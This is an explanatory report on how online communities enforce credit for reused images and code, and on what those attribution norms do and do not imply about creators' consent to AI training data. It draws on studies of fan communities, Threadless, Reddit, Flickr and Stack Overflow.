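# What online attribution norms reveal about consent expectations for AI training data

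## What is attribution, and how does it differ from consent?

Attribution is information that names the maker or source of a work, such as a signature on a painting, a byline, or a name under a photograph. Many online communities expect people who reuse an image to include that name, and members scold or shun those who leave it out. Consent is agreement to a use before it happens. The two subjects became linked when companies began to train image generators on huge numbers of pictures from the open web, mostly without asking the people who made them. Customs about crediting images are older than the generators, and researchers have documented them, so they look like useful evidence of what people expect when a company trains a model on their work. The strength of that evidence depends on how close a demand for credit comes to a demand for consent.

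Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a lighthouse on a portfolio site, with their name under it. A stranger reposts it on a message board with the caption "cosy lighthouse at dusk" and no name. Months later, a program copies the board's pages, and the drawing ends up in an image generator's training data, the images, text and other material the model learns from. The illustrator now has grounds for two complaints, one against the stranger and one against the generator's developer.

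When a stranger reuses an illustrator's drawing, the complaint is usually about credit, the acknowledgement that a person who reuses a work gives to its maker. Attribution is the broader term, because the name can also come from other sources, such as the illustrator's own signature or an automatic field on a website. The illustrator might also have wanted payment or permission, meaning the chance to agree to this particular use beforehand. Meeting one of these demands doesn't necessarily meet the others. The stranger could have named the illustrator without asking, or asked and then left the name off, and a developer could pay for a million drawings and name nobody.

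| Demand | What it would mean for the stranger | What it could mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Put the illustrator's name beside the picture | Name the illustrator in a list of training sources, or beside an output |
| Permission | Ask before posting | Get agreement before training |
| Payment | Pay for the right to post | Pay for the training copy, or share revenue |

A licence is permission that an owner gives in advance, on stated conditions. The best-known examples online are the Creative Commons licences, which are standard public licences that let anyone reuse a work. All six main versions require attribution. Gilliland (2026), in *An Artist's Reflection on Visual Artists' Rights (Sec. 106A)*, calls credit "the crux of the bargain" that authors strike when they use these licences. If the illustrator had chosen one, the stranger would have had to meet its conditions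 (licence compliance) but would not have needed to ask, and the missing name would have been a breach.

Where nobody has granted a licence, the default rule largely determines whether a developer may use a drawing. Under an opt-in rule, the developer may use it only if its maker or owner has agreed. Under an opt-out rule, silence counts as agreement, so the developer may use it unless one of them has objected. European copyright law takes the opt-out approach to much AI training. Website operators often object through robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated crawlers may fetch.

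That file belongs to the website, though, and the illustrator may have no say in it. A consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users is called delegated consent, and it makes it less clear who has agreed to what. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines data consent as permission to use data for model training, and treats it as obtained when whoever uses the data follows the procedure set by the data host or data owner. The host and owner of the lighthouse image are different people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) further separates the owner of an image, the person who uploads it and the host of the site. The message board could allow every crawler even if the illustrator has never visited the site or agreed to anything.

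### How a web image reaches a model

Different organisations usually handle different steps in turning web pages into training data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, archives web pages and publishes them in regular snapshots. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe building a dataset from these snapshots, which then held around three billion pages each. They searched the pages for images with alt text, the short description that a screen reader reads aloud or a browser shows when an image fails to load. They downloaded those images, removed tiny files and very short texts, and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to filter out poor matches. This last filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs, leaving just under six billion.

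They released a table without the pictures. Each row gives an image's web address, its text, its height and width, the match score, and automated scores for watermarks and unsafe content. The table has no column for the author, the licence or the page on which the image appeared. A developer who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that downloads whatever it finds at the addresses. The makers of Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, trained it on parts of this dataset.

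Developers still build on such collections. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana et al., 2026) offers 103.8 million image-text pairs, more than 60% of which come from LAION and COYO, a similar collection. Both were drawn from Common Crawl. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes an image generator trained partly on about 326 million pairs from existing web-scale datasets. Many companies do not disclose their training data, so it is harder to know how much the largest commercial models depend on such collections.

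A creator's name can be lost at almost every point, most obviously when a stranger reposts the work. It can also be lost during upload, because an image file can carry the creator's name and a copyright notice in hidden fields that a website may delete. For *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), members of the IPTC, the group behind a widely used photo metadata standard, uploaded an image with known values in those fields and checked what remained. Files saved from Unsplash, Pexels and Pixabay had lost them. Flickr displayed the account owner in place of the embedded creator, which would credit the wrong person for a reposted drawing. The test is old, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) still lists removal of metadata on upload as a problem with some social media sites.

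When curators turn web pages into a dataset, they keep only each image's address and alt text. They leave behind the illustrator's name under the drawing, the Creative Commons notice in the footer and the site's terms of use. The address is a poor substitute, as Lee and colleagues found when they audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs made in much the same way. Among samples from the 50 most common domains, about 46% came from content-delivery networks and website-hosting services, whose own terms are little guide to the sites that store pictures there. In a subset of 47.7 million downloadable pairs with English captions, they found a filled-in copyright field in 2.3% of the files and a copyright notice in 0.2% of the captions. Nobody knows how many of the others once had a name attached, so these figures don't measure how many names were lost, but they do show that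 a developer has little to go on.

Cleaning a dataset can even remove the signed copy of an image and keep an unsigned one. Among near-identical images, Aubin and colleagues kept the one with the highest resolution and aesthetic score, and later they removed 3.36 million images that detectors flagged as probably watermarked. If the illustrator had marked the drawing and the stranger had cropped the mark off, the stranger's copy could be the one left in the dataset. Aubin and colleagues also blocked known stock-photo sites, and they add that these exclusions "are not a representation of legal clearance".

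Captions are the last place where a creator's name might stay with a picture, and developers increasingly rewrite them. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, the industry's standard practice is to replace raw web text with dense descriptions written by AI models. A model that sees only a picture of a lighthouse will describe the lighthouse but is unlikely to name the picture's creator. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) went further and removed any mention of artists still living after 1954, because a captioning model might attach a living artist's name to an old picture in a similar style, and users would then wrongly conclude that the artist's work was in the training data. Rewriting captions doesn't have to remove names. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) treats the original web text as "provenance-bearing context", and for images whose text fits moderately well, it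 gives the captioning model that text along with the picture so that names survive the rewriting.

Licences can be misleading as well as missing. CommonPool's curators released it under a Creative Commons attribution licence, but as Hong and colleagues point out, the licence covers the table of image web addresses, not the images themselves. A developer can't use it to determine the terms for an individual image.

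### Legal duties and informal norms

An attribution norm is a community's informal rule that people who reuse a work should name its maker. Unlike a legal duty, which a court can enforce, it is backed by social penalties. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* describes the right of attribution as an author's right "to be credited as the author of their work", but American law contains no such general right for most works.

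The main exception dates from 1990, after the United States had joined the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that requires members to recognise authors' personal rights in some form. *17 U.S.C. §106A. Rights of certain authors to attribution and integrity* lets authors claim authorship of "a work of visual art". The definition is narrow, partly because the film industry opposed a broader one. As Gilliland explains, it covers drawings, prints and sculptures that exist as a single copy or in a signed, numbered edition of at most 200, along with some exhibition photographs. It excludes electronic publications and reproductions. If the lighthouse began on paper, that original may qualify, but the copy on the web does not.

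Other laws fill little of the gap. Tushnet (2007), in *Naming Rights*, recounts how authors could once argue under trademark law that a missing or false name deceived people about a work's origin. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that argument in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp* (2003) by reading "origin" as the source of the physical product. Federal law also protects copyright information attached to a work, but removing it is unlawful only where the removal helps someone infringe. Contracts can secure credit for authors with bargaining power, but the illustrator has no contract with the stranger. Views differ on whether the remaining legal tools are enough, though the disagreement matters little for an ordinary picture on the web. *Toward a New Fair Use Standard* (2023) concludes that they are insufficient. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks they still provide important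 protections, though it too suggests amendments that Congress could consider.

The illustrator still has rights. Copyright arises when someone creates a work and gives them control over copying, though whether that control reaches AI training is a question courts have begun to answer. Tushnet writes that in American law control comes first, compensation sometimes replaces it, and credit is "a distant third", despite strong norms in favour of credit across society. Norms can also be stricter than law about permission. *Understanding Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities* (Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman, 2015) found that on one fan-fiction site, the community's own norm was stricter than the site's policy, which was stricter than the law.

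Tushnet nonetheless argued against a general legal right to credit, saying that legitimate claims to it are "too varied and contextual" for a statute to capture. If so, it is also risky to assume that a norm from one setting applies in another.

### From credit to consent in four steps

An argument that reads expectations about AI training off attribution norms has to make four claims:

1. Communities enforce credit. People who repost without a name face correction, complaints or exclusion, often enough for the rule to be real and not just a line in a site's guidelines.
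2. Enforcement shows what people think is owed for reuse. This could fail if a vocal minority does the enforcing, or if what angers people is a false claim of authorship and not the reuse.
3. The same expectation covers AI training. A repost shows the whole drawing to an audience, with an obvious place for a name. Training uses the drawing to adjust a model's internal numbers, and the eventual output may resemble no single source.
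4. The wider public shares the expectation. People who post on art forums chose to be there. Fiesler and colleagues, who analysed 339 forum posts about copyright from eight creative communities, had no demographic data on the posters and made no claim that they represent content creators generally, let alone everyone else.

If the norm is about credit, even evidence for all four steps would show only that people expect credit. Inferring an expectation of consent also requires evidence that people who want to be named want to be asked, and Tushnet's account of the copyright debate gives a reason to doubt this. Some supporters of attribution think copyright already controls too much and favour credit as a substitute for control. Creative Commons fits this view because it treats uses without payment or case-by-case approval as legitimate as long as the creator is named. Others want authors to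 have both credit and control over most uses of their work. Both groups would scold the stranger over the uncredited lighthouse, but they could easily disagree about whether a developer needs the illustrator's agreement, so the scolding would not show which view a person holds.

The claim that attribution norms predict views on AI training may be about individuals, meaning that a person who insists on credit for reposts is more likely than other people to want a say over training. Testing this requires asking the same people about both.

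The claim may instead be about the content of the norms. A community that demands credit from reposters would then demand credit from AI companies, and one that demands that reposters ask first would demand the same of AI companies. Comparing the two sets of demands would test this. They can differ even when the same people make them, since someone might want only credit from a fellow fan but a veto over a corporation's use.

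The loosest reading is that both views are common in the population. Two unrelated polls can establish that, but they can't show whether the same people hold both views. Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 think reposters should give credit and 70 think AI developers should get permission. The number who hold both views could be anything from 40 to 70, and the poll results would be the same. If the views were unrelated, about 49 people would hold both. If only 40 did, people who care about credit would be less likely to think developers should get permission, since 40 of those 70 people (57%) would think so, compared with all 30 of the people who don't care about credit.

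## How do online communities enforce credit for images?

Members of online communities do most of the enforcing themselves. Someone recognises a picture, finds the original and complains in public, and others join in until the person who posted the copy adds the creator's name, takes the picture down or leaves. Field studies of fans, T-shirt designers and Reddit users all describe some version of this. This kind of enforcement protects popular pictures much better than obscure ones. Much of the anger is about people pretending to have made a picture, which is a narrower complaint than people leaving out the creator's name.

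### What fans expect of each other

Fans who draw, write or edit videos about existing films, books and games build on other people's characters, so they have had to decide what kinds of reuse are acceptable. In *Creativity, Copyright, and Close-Knit Communities*, Fiesler and Bruckman (2019) asked 15 of these fans about their "unwritten rules". The participants, recruited through the blogging sites Tumblr and LiveJournal, were 13 women and 2 men aged 19 to 39, most of them in the United States (Fiesler and Bruckman's slides on the study, *Copyright, Creativity, and Close-Knit Communities*).

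The interviews revealed three consistent norms: fans should credit one another, not make money from fan fiction, and avoid drawing copyright owners' attention to the community. *The Role of Copyright in Online Creative Communities* (Fiesler, 2015), a dissertation with an earlier account of the interviews, treats permission as a fourth norm.

Whether fans are expected to give credit depends on whose work they are using. Most interviewees saw no need to name a studio, because everyone already knows who owns the Avengers, but they thought it essential to name another fan whose work they used. Tumblr's reblog button shares a drawing with a link to the original post. Saving the file and uploading it as a new post breaks that link, and Tumblr users treat reposting this way without credit as plagiarism.

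Fiesler attributes the difference to how fans reward each other. Few are paid for their work, so recognition is their main reward, and anyone who reposts a drawing without naming the artist takes that away. One interviewee described a friend who believed another fan had taken her story idea. The friend was upset that the other fan got "more social capital" for it.

Permission follows a different pattern, which in the interviews looks roughly like this:

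| What a fan does | Name the source? | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Draws or writes about a studio's characters | Usually unnecessary | No |
| Draws a scene from another fan's story | Yes | No |
| Writes a sequel to another fan's story | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads another fan's drawing as a new post | Yes | Some say never to do it at all |

All ten interviewees who had a view on reworking other fans' stories thought the writer should ask permission. Of the ten who had a view on professional authors who object to fan fiction, only two thought fans should defer to the objection. Several interviewees noticed the double standard, and one defended it on the grounds that the studios "got paid and we're all working for free".

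In a talk, Fiesler (2015) contrasted this duty to ask with the looser rules of site policy and of fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some reuse without permission. Fans do care about permission, even though they use studio characters freely.

Fans also treat selling as a separate matter. All 12 interviewees with a strong opinion objected to selling fan fiction, but 10 of them accepted the sale of fan art. None could say exactly why, though some guessed that pictures take more work and others that a story stays closer to the original. Charity auctions were acceptable because the writer kept none of the money. Fans reacted much more harshly to FanLib, a company that media-industry insiders set up with $3 million to make money from fan fiction. One fan wrote that "we will not be controlled by the likes of you". Following the backlash, FanLib closed in 2008, about a year after its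 launch.

Fans learn these rules by watching what others do, and seldom from a written list. One interviewee read Tumblr for about a year before opening an account. Mistaken habits can spread this way too. Many fans began their stories with a notice such as "I don't own these characters" because everyone else did. The notice has no legal force, but some sites required it. Another common mistake was thinking that giving credit helps make reuse legal. Fans who moved from LiveJournal to Tumblr kept their norms, though one thought people had become much stricter about attribution since the move.

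Fiesler and Bruckman conclude that the norms work partly because fans share a strong social identity. Someone who sees fandom as part of their identity has more reason to learn its rules and more to lose from exclusion. Fiesler also interviewed five musicians who remix video-game music. They valued credit too, but spoke less about community and left enforcement to their site's moderators. This fits the explanation, though the musicians also differed in other ways. Nearly all of them wrote original music, and they were more concerned about protecting it.

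Interviews like these are good evidence of what the rules are, but not of how often people follow them, and fans who volunteer to discuss etiquette may care about it more than most. The subject also comes up outside interviews. Fiesler and colleagues estimated that 3% of public forum posts on DeviantArt, a large art-sharing site, concerned copyright, as did 11% on the smaller Fanart Central, although these figures include worries about lawsuits as well as complaints about copying.

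### Copying in a T-shirt contest

Threadless is a T-shirt company that chooses its designs through an ongoing online contest. Members submit designs, other members score them and comment, and the company prints a few of the favourites. Designers want advice from the members they compete with for money, so they have to show unfinished work to the people best placed to steal it. The company counted 3.2 million participants in 2014, far too many for its staff to police.

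In *Intellectual Property Norms in Online Communities*, Bauer, Franke and Tuertscher (2016) searched more than 1.2 million posts on the site for phrases such as "rip off" and "copied my", and found 155 cases in which someone accused a member of copying. Of these, 36 involved a whole design, 33 involved part of one, and 91 involved only the idea behind it, such as a visual pun on "butterfly", with a little overlap between the groups. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so here too the norm was stricter than the law.

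They summarised what they read as seven norms. Members must not copy designs. Anyone who wants to reuse part of a design must ask its designer and give credit. The other four norms are about procedure. Members should investigate suspicious designs, make any copying public, give the accused a fair hearing, and join in the punishment.

To check this list, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 166 members. Some 96% agreed that the ban on copying was an established rule. The figures were 89% for the duty to ask, 79% for the duty to give credit, and 66% for the duty to join in punishing. Very active members were overrepresented, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of less active members.

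On Threadless, credit doesn't replace permission, and slightly more members recognised the duty to ask permission than the duty to give credit. Permission seems to have been easy to get, since the researchers found no case in which a designer refused. The evidence for both duties is weaker than the survey suggests, because each came up in only 11 of the 155 disputes.

Bauer and colleagues then tested whether members would act on these norms. With the company's consent, they copied 64 randomly chosen designs over six months and submitted each copy under a false name, four weeks after the original. By then about 1,200 other designs had arrived. Members spotted 30 of the copies, or 47%, after 1.4 days on average. They caught all three copies of designs that had scored well enough to have a reasonable chance of being printed. They caught copies of 22 of the 32 more popular designs, but only 8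 of the 32 less popular ones.

Bauer and colleagues call the system remarkably effective and infer that little copying took place beyond the 155 cases. The experiment supports the first conclusion for popular designs but counts against the second, because members missed more than half of the exact copies that the researchers planted. A search through complaints can find only the copies that someone noticed, and copies of a detail or an idea are presumably harder to spot than exact ones. Visible cases fell from 0.14% of submissions in 2005 and 2006 to 0.03% in 2011. That may mean that people copied less, or that members looked less closely at each design as submissions grew by more than 30% a year.

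The test also involved an unusually clear offence. Each copy was a complete design that someone appeared to be entering as their own work in a contest with prize money. The test therefore provides little evidence of how members would treat someone who shared an uncredited design without claiming to have made it.

### Pictures that "belong to the internet"

Reposting without any prize at stake is common on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. *It Belongs to the Internet* (Meese, 2014) studied one of them, r/aww, where people post pictures of cute animals. At the time, the forum had more than 4.2 million subscribers and asked them to post their own pictures where possible or else "attribute original content creators". Volunteer moderators enforced this rule haphazardly, so users did much of the enforcement themselves.

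In one thread, someone posted a photograph of a kitten "hunting" a toy mouse. Within a day another user had identified the amateur photographer and linked to the photographer's profile, though the person who had reused the picture still had not given credit. In another thread, three users pointed out on the same day that a picture of a cat at a steering wheel was a repost.

Other users see no point in this. They say that a popular picture belongs to the internet, that anyone who has already seen it can ignore it, or that any attention may help its creator. Meese still judged that the forum had a "fairly consistent standard of attribution", but based this on a handful of threads and did not count how many reposts went unchallenged.

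Reddit users earn points called "karma" when others vote for what they post, so a person who reposts a successful picture collects points for someone else's find. Some of the anger at reposts may therefore be about fairness among Reddit users rather than fairness to the photographer, who may not even use the site.

Karma Court is a satirical forum where volunteers play judges and lawyers, but its users put real effort into punishing false claims of authorship. Its charge of "GrandTheft.jpg" covers people who repost a picture "while claiming credit for the post". Its rules allow a repost if the person admits that it is one, if the picture has been off a forum's front page for at least a week, or if the original poster has fewer than 30,000 points. None of these conditions requires the photographer's name, so a permitted repost can leave the maker anonymous.

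The design of Reddit and Imgur, which hosted many of Reddit's images, also made credit harder to give. Reddit encouraged users to link directly to image files, and Imgur did not require a creator's name or a link to the creator's own site. Benjamin Grelle, a blogger who published as The Frogman, estimated that Imgur had earned about $20,000 in advertising from his work, and asked it for either a novelty cheque for $10,000 or a proper attribution system. He was happy for people to share his work, but he wanted his name attached so that fans could find his website, where he could earn some money. The writer Chris Menning tried to supply his own attribution by linking to his site whenever he posted on Reddit, but its administrators banned him as a spammer.

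### From a suspicious picture to exclusion

If the illustrator's lighthouse drawing appears without a name in a community that cares about credit, the illustrator probably won't be the one who notices. On Threadless, designers discovered only 5 of the 155 cases themselves. In all, 111 members found cases, and 97 of them found one each. The other 14, whom some members called the "Threadless police", each found several, up to 11. Bauer and colleagues looked more closely at three of these 14. Each was a productive designer who had rated around 80,000 designs, which helps explain how they could recognise copies.

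Someone who suspects copying then needs evidence. Accusers on Threadless would post a link to the earlier design, and others criticised anyone who alleged theft without one. Because the site kept all its old designs searchable, members could often compare two pictures and their dates in minutes. The lighthouse drawing would be harder to trace if it came from a portfolio site that nobody in the community visits.

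If members suspect that a picture came from an image generator, they may have no original to link to. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Chinese community of artists and clients handles such cases. An accuser challenges the artist to draw a new picture on a livestream, often with money at stake, and members then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed one. The 17 people interviewed were all accusers, accused artists or go-betweens, and most described cases that the accuser had won or that someone had called off. A livestream can show that an artist can draw, but it can't prove how they made an earlier picture. These disputes are about undisclosed AI use rather than missing names, but members enforce the norm in a similar way, through a public accusation, a demand for proof and a verdict from other members.

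Complaints about missing credit usually appear beside the picture. On Threadless, members wrote them in the comments under the design. Tumblr users reblog the offending post with a link to the original, and some ask others to spread the complaint under the tag "art theft". A fan with many followers can do far more damage than one with few. Some complaints are milder. One of Fiesler's interviewees said that if someone wrote a sequel to her story without asking, she would probably just send a message asking why and thanking them.

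Fiesler uses criminologist John Braithwaite's work to distinguish between shaming that drives people out and shaming that teaches them how to do better. The gentler kind relies on the person wanting to belong, so it should suit close-knit groups of fans better than huge, anonymous sites.

The accused may then get a chance to reply. On Threadless, concern for a fair hearing appeared in about two-thirds of the disputes, and the best defence was that the original designer had agreed to the copying. If members were not persuaded, they could punish the copier together, and they did so in 49 of the 155 cases. The most common penalty, used in 79% of those 49 cases, was to give the copier many of the lowest possible scores. Members publicly censured the copier in 42% and put them on a watch list in 15%.

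Ordinary members can embarrass someone, but they usually need a moderator or the company to remove the picture. During the Threadless experiment, the company had an agreement with the researchers and deleted each copy, along with the account that posted it, as soon as a member spotted the copy. One of Fiesler's interviewees said that the story archive FanFiction.net would take down a plagiarised story after a report.

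Fans described exclusion as the worst penalty. One LiveJournal group kept a list of known plagiarists. Several interviewees, including some who had not been in fandom at the time, told the same story about a fan-fiction writer accused of plagiarism many years earlier. The writer had since become a professional author, but fans still called them a "dirty plagiarist".

The effects were milder on Threadless, where anyone could open an account. About 23% of those caught stopped participating and 34% became less active, but the rest contributed at least as much as before. Only 7% committed another violation under the same username. Among designers whose work someone had copied, 72% stayed at least as active as before. Bauer and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of those who left might have left anyway.

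### When enforcement fails

An illustrator with a small audience has little protection, because few people can recognise the drawing. A popular offender can also be hard to punish. One of Fiesler's interviewees recalled fans trying and failing to drive out some accused plagiarists, because the accused had too many admirers who took no part in the policing. On sites where people act anonymously, an offender can open a new account, and the 7% figure for repeat offences on Threadless would not include anyone who did.

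Newcomers may break a rule before they have had a chance to learn it, or bring a different rule from elsewhere. A Threadless member said that young people from fan-art communities could have "totally different expectations" of what was acceptable. On Reddit, the volunteers of Karma Court severely reprimanded a new user who confessed to reposting without credit.

For *Social Norm Vulnerability and its Consequences for Privacy and Safety*, Dym and Fiesler (2020) interviewed 25 fans in 2018 about why long-standing norms sometimes break down. They identified tensions between sub-communities, the arrival of outsiders who don't understand the norms, and, most prominently, platforms whose design doesn't support the norms. On Tumblr, for example, users could delete replies to their own posts and block other people, but fans had no tools to moderate their communities.

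Dym and Fiesler studied privacy and safety, but similar weaknesses would affect credit. Someone who reposts a drawing on Tumblr could delete the reply that names its maker, and fans would have no moderator of their own to appeal to. Outsiders are even harder to influence, because the penalties work on people who care about their standing in the group. A company that collects pictures with an automated crawler has no score or reputation among members to lose.

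Enforcement can also go too far when it relies on public exposure, such as the "pin of shame", in which creators pin an inappropriate comment where everyone can see it. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) cites research in which public shaming escalated into group harassment. An artist whom Shen and colleagues interviewed reported cyberbullying to the police after an accusation of AI use. Fans worry about this too. One supported calling people out but didn't want others to "send out the pitchforks for what might be an honest mistake".

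### People who don't see themselves as creators

In late 2016 and early 2017, 16 people in Sydney who used social media at least once a week discussed credit and reuse in four group interviews. They generally agreed that people should credit what they share, but admitted that they often didn't do so themselves. Some said they couldn't find the source among so many copies, and one complained that Facebook and Twitter did nothing to prompt users to think about credit.

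The participants cared more about some images than others. One would be pleased if a stranger shared her throwaway joke, but would feel differently about something that had taken time and expressed her values. Another would worry about the reuse of work she had created herself, and contrasted that work with her Instagram account, which was mostly photographs of street art. By this standard, the lighthouse drawing would deserve credit, but a quick holiday snap might not. However, the participants didn't apply the standard consistently when they shared other people's pictures.

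The platform also mattered. Several participants saw Instagram as a place for one's own pictures and Twitter as one where anyone could share things. Facebook fell in between, and one person felt uneasy about strangers sharing what she posted there because her audience was smaller and more intimate. These views are partly about permission, since they concern whether a picture should be shared at all.

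Stricter habits reappeared where people shared an interest and knew each other. Food enthusiasts on Instagram marked borrowed photographs with a camera emoji and tagged the source account. One participant said they took care to do this because the photographers were their peers, colleagues and friends. The sample is far too small to represent the public, but it suggests that people can value credit in general and still reliably give it only to those whose opinion matters to them.

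Participants in all the groups accepted a good deal of borrowing between ordinary users but objected when a company built a business on other people's posts. One participant called reuse for profit outright theft. Crediting the original poster might not satisfy someone who holds that view.

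## How often do people credit images and follow licences?

The people in Sydney who thought reposters should give credit, but admitted they often didn't, seem fairly typical. Researchers who trace copies of pictures or code usually find that most copies have no name, link or licence notice. The rates vary a lot, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as credit.

Leaving out a name doesn't always break a licence. According to Creative Commons' *thoughts on non amicable enforcement of cc licenses* (2020), its licences require only attribution that is "reasonable" in the circumstances, and anyone whose use falls under an exception such as fair use doesn't need the licence at all. The copyright on many online pictures has also expired. The counts are therefore better evidence of what people do than of how often they break the law.

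### Flickr photos on blogs

In *Policy-Aware Content Reuse on the Web*, Seneviratne, Kagal and Berners-Lee (2009) put the rate of attribution violations at "around 70-90%" for images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that then held more than 100 million images under Creative Commons licences. They used an index of blogs to collect three samples of about 70 websites that displayed pictures directly from Flickr's servers. A program then searched the code immediately around each picture for the photographer's Flickr name, a link to their profile or a link to the original. It flagged 78%, 80% and 94% of the images in the three samples as lacking proper credit.

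Many of these were false alarms. People who stored their photos on Flickr and displayed them on their own blogs had seen no need to credit themselves. The researchers checked the samples by hand, and a longer account of the experiment, *License Violations Assessment on the WWW*, lists how many images they confirmed as violations. It also gives a precision for each sample, which should be the share of flagged images that were real violations. The two sets of figures conflict:

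| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 426 | 241 | 466 |
| Flagged by the program | 78% (about 332) | 80% (about 193) | 94% (about 438) |
| Confirmed by hand | 183 | 113 | 268 |
| Confirmed images as a share of those flagged | 55% | 59% | 61% |
| Stated precision | 55% | 42% | 39% |
| Violations among all images, using the counts | 43% | 47% | 58% |
| Violations among all images, using the stated precision | 43% | 34% | 37% |

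The stated precision matches the counts only for the first sample. For the other two, the stated figures are close to 100% minus the precision calculated from the counts, so they are probably the shares of false alarms. The published paper doesn't show which figures are right, because it gives the precision as between 55% and 40% without the counts, and it keeps the uncorrected range in its abstract. Depending on which figures are right, between about 34% and 58% of the images in a sample were violations.

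That range still understates how often bloggers failed to credit other people, because the total includes bloggers' own photos. In the first sample, about 94 images were credited and 183 should have been but weren't. If the false alarms were all bloggers' own photos, about 66% of other people's photos lacked credit. The same calculation gives 63% to 70% for the second sample and 86% to 91% for the third. The abstract's range is too high as a share of all the images, but it may be about right for other people's photos.

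Some of the remaining violations may not be violations. The program checked for credits only beside each picture, so it would have missed a list of credits at the end of a post. According to the published account, the manual check cleared only images that definitely belonged to the blogger, so someone who used different pseudonyms on Flickr and their blog could still count as a violator. The samples also left out everyone who saved a photo and uploaded it elsewhere, as the stranger did with the lighthouse drawing. They had already broken the link to Flickr, so they may have given credit less often. With only about 70 websites in each sample, one blogger with a large gallery could have changed the result by several percentage points.

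### Pinterest and Wikimedia Commons

On Pinterest, users "pin" pictures from other websites to themed boards, and each pin links to the page it came from. For *The Pin-Bang Theory* (2013), researchers examined 100 random pins whose image files contained an artist's name in their hidden fields. They looked for the copyright holder's name in several places:

- In 11 cases, the person who pinned the picture had named the copyright holder in the description.
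- Another 6 pins came from what appeared to be the copyright holder's own Pinterest profile.
- For 46 pins, the researchers found no credit on Pinterest or on the page the picture came from.
- For 8 pins, the original website no longer existed.

That leaves 29 pictures whose maker could be identified only by clicking through to the original page. The attribution rate was 11% counting only credit given by the person reusing the picture, and 46% counting any attribution within a click. The sample wasn't typical, because only about 16% of the images the researchers first checked had an artist's name in the file. Photographers who label their files may also be more likely to put their names on their websites.

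More recently, Kelly (2019), in *Reuse of Wikimedia Commons Cultural Heritage Images on the Wider Web*, used Google's reverse image search to find copies of 171 images from museums, libraries and archives. The images were all on Wikimedia Commons, the free media library that supplies Wikipedia. She analysed 755 uses outside Wikipedia and related sites. About half were on blogs, social media and other sites where users post content.

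Only 40 of the 755 uses had any licence or copyright statement, and 16 of those statements differed at least slightly from the one on Wikimedia Commons. More uses, 147 (19%), gave some form of credit. But Kelly counted the title of a work and the institution that held it as credit, and 50 of the 147 credited Wikimedia Commons or Wikipedia, so the share that named the photographer or artist could be well below 19%.

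Much of this was lawful because about three-quarters of the images were in the public domain, where copyright no longer restricted their use and credit wasn't required. The images under Creative Commons licences are a better test of compliance. Kelly found that only 9% of those reused elsewhere were labelled as Creative Commons, but this doesn't measure how often people failed to give credit, since a page can name the photographer and omit the licence. People seldom misrepresented the pictures. Kelly judged only three uses entirely wrong, including a blog post that labelled Gerald Ford as Richard Nixon.

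These counts leave out people who read a licence and decided to use another picture. In *What is the Commons Worth?*, Erickson, Rodriguez Perez and Rodriguez Perez (2018) provide some evidence that this happens. They searched for copies of 10,000 random images from Wikimedia Commons and found 54,758 uses, though 65% of the images had none. They then compared images under different licences, adjusting for differences such as age, size and file format.

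Images that required attribution had 27% lower odds of use than public-domain images. The odds were 35% lower for share-alike images, whose adaptations must carry the same licence. On commercial sites, the odds were 37% lower for attribution images and 38% lower for share-alike images. If 40% of public-domain images were in use, 27% lower odds would mean that about 33% of similar images requiring attribution were in use.

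Erickson and colleagues suggest that the conditions put off commercial users in particular. If so, at least some people read licences and take them seriously. But the comparison did not adjust for what the pictures showed, and public-domain collections may contain more of the historical photographs and famous artworks that people want. Software doesn't show the same pattern. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) found that developers generally did not copy public-domain code more than other code, and copied it less in JavaScript and Ruby projects. The paper suggests that developers may be unsure of the legal status of public-domain code.

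### Copied code and AI models

Code is easier to study than pictures because exact copies are easy to find and the source often has a permanent address. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, publishes its users' answers under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution and share-alike. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, searched for copies of these answers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects. They limited the study to the programming language Java and searched in three ways:

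| What they searched for | Files with copies | Copies with a link to Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 snippets that programmers linked to most, in all public Java files | 4,198 | 9.6% |
| 222 snippets, in 2,313 popular projects | 297 | 24% |
| Exact copies of more than 20,000 longer snippets, in 64,281 projects | 1,369 | 7.6% |

Baltes and Diehl conclude that programmers attribute at most a quarter of the snippets they copy. At most 1.8% of the projects with copied code complied fully, by both giving attribution and using a compatible licence.

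Even the attributed copies seldom named the author. Baltes and Diehl examined a sample of 100 references to Stack Overflow answers and found that 89 were only a link and 8 were a link with the author's username. If that pattern holds generally, only about 2% of copied snippets credit their author by name. But a link leads to the author, and many programmers would probably consider it enough.

Programmers described themselves as more careful than these searches suggest. In one survey by Baltes and Diehl, 49% of 122 respondents said they had given no reference the last time they copied a snippet. In another, of 87 people whose projects appeared to contain copies, 41% said the same. A few careless programmers could account for some of the difference if they made many of the copies, since the searches counted copies rather than people. People may also remember the times they gave credit better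 than the times they didn't.

*Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto, 2017) reports a separate survey that found less attribution. Of 87 Stack Overflow visitors who had copied code from the site, 62% said they never gave attribution. Most of the participants came through Facebook posts or a Thai technology forum, so the figure may not apply to programmers in general.

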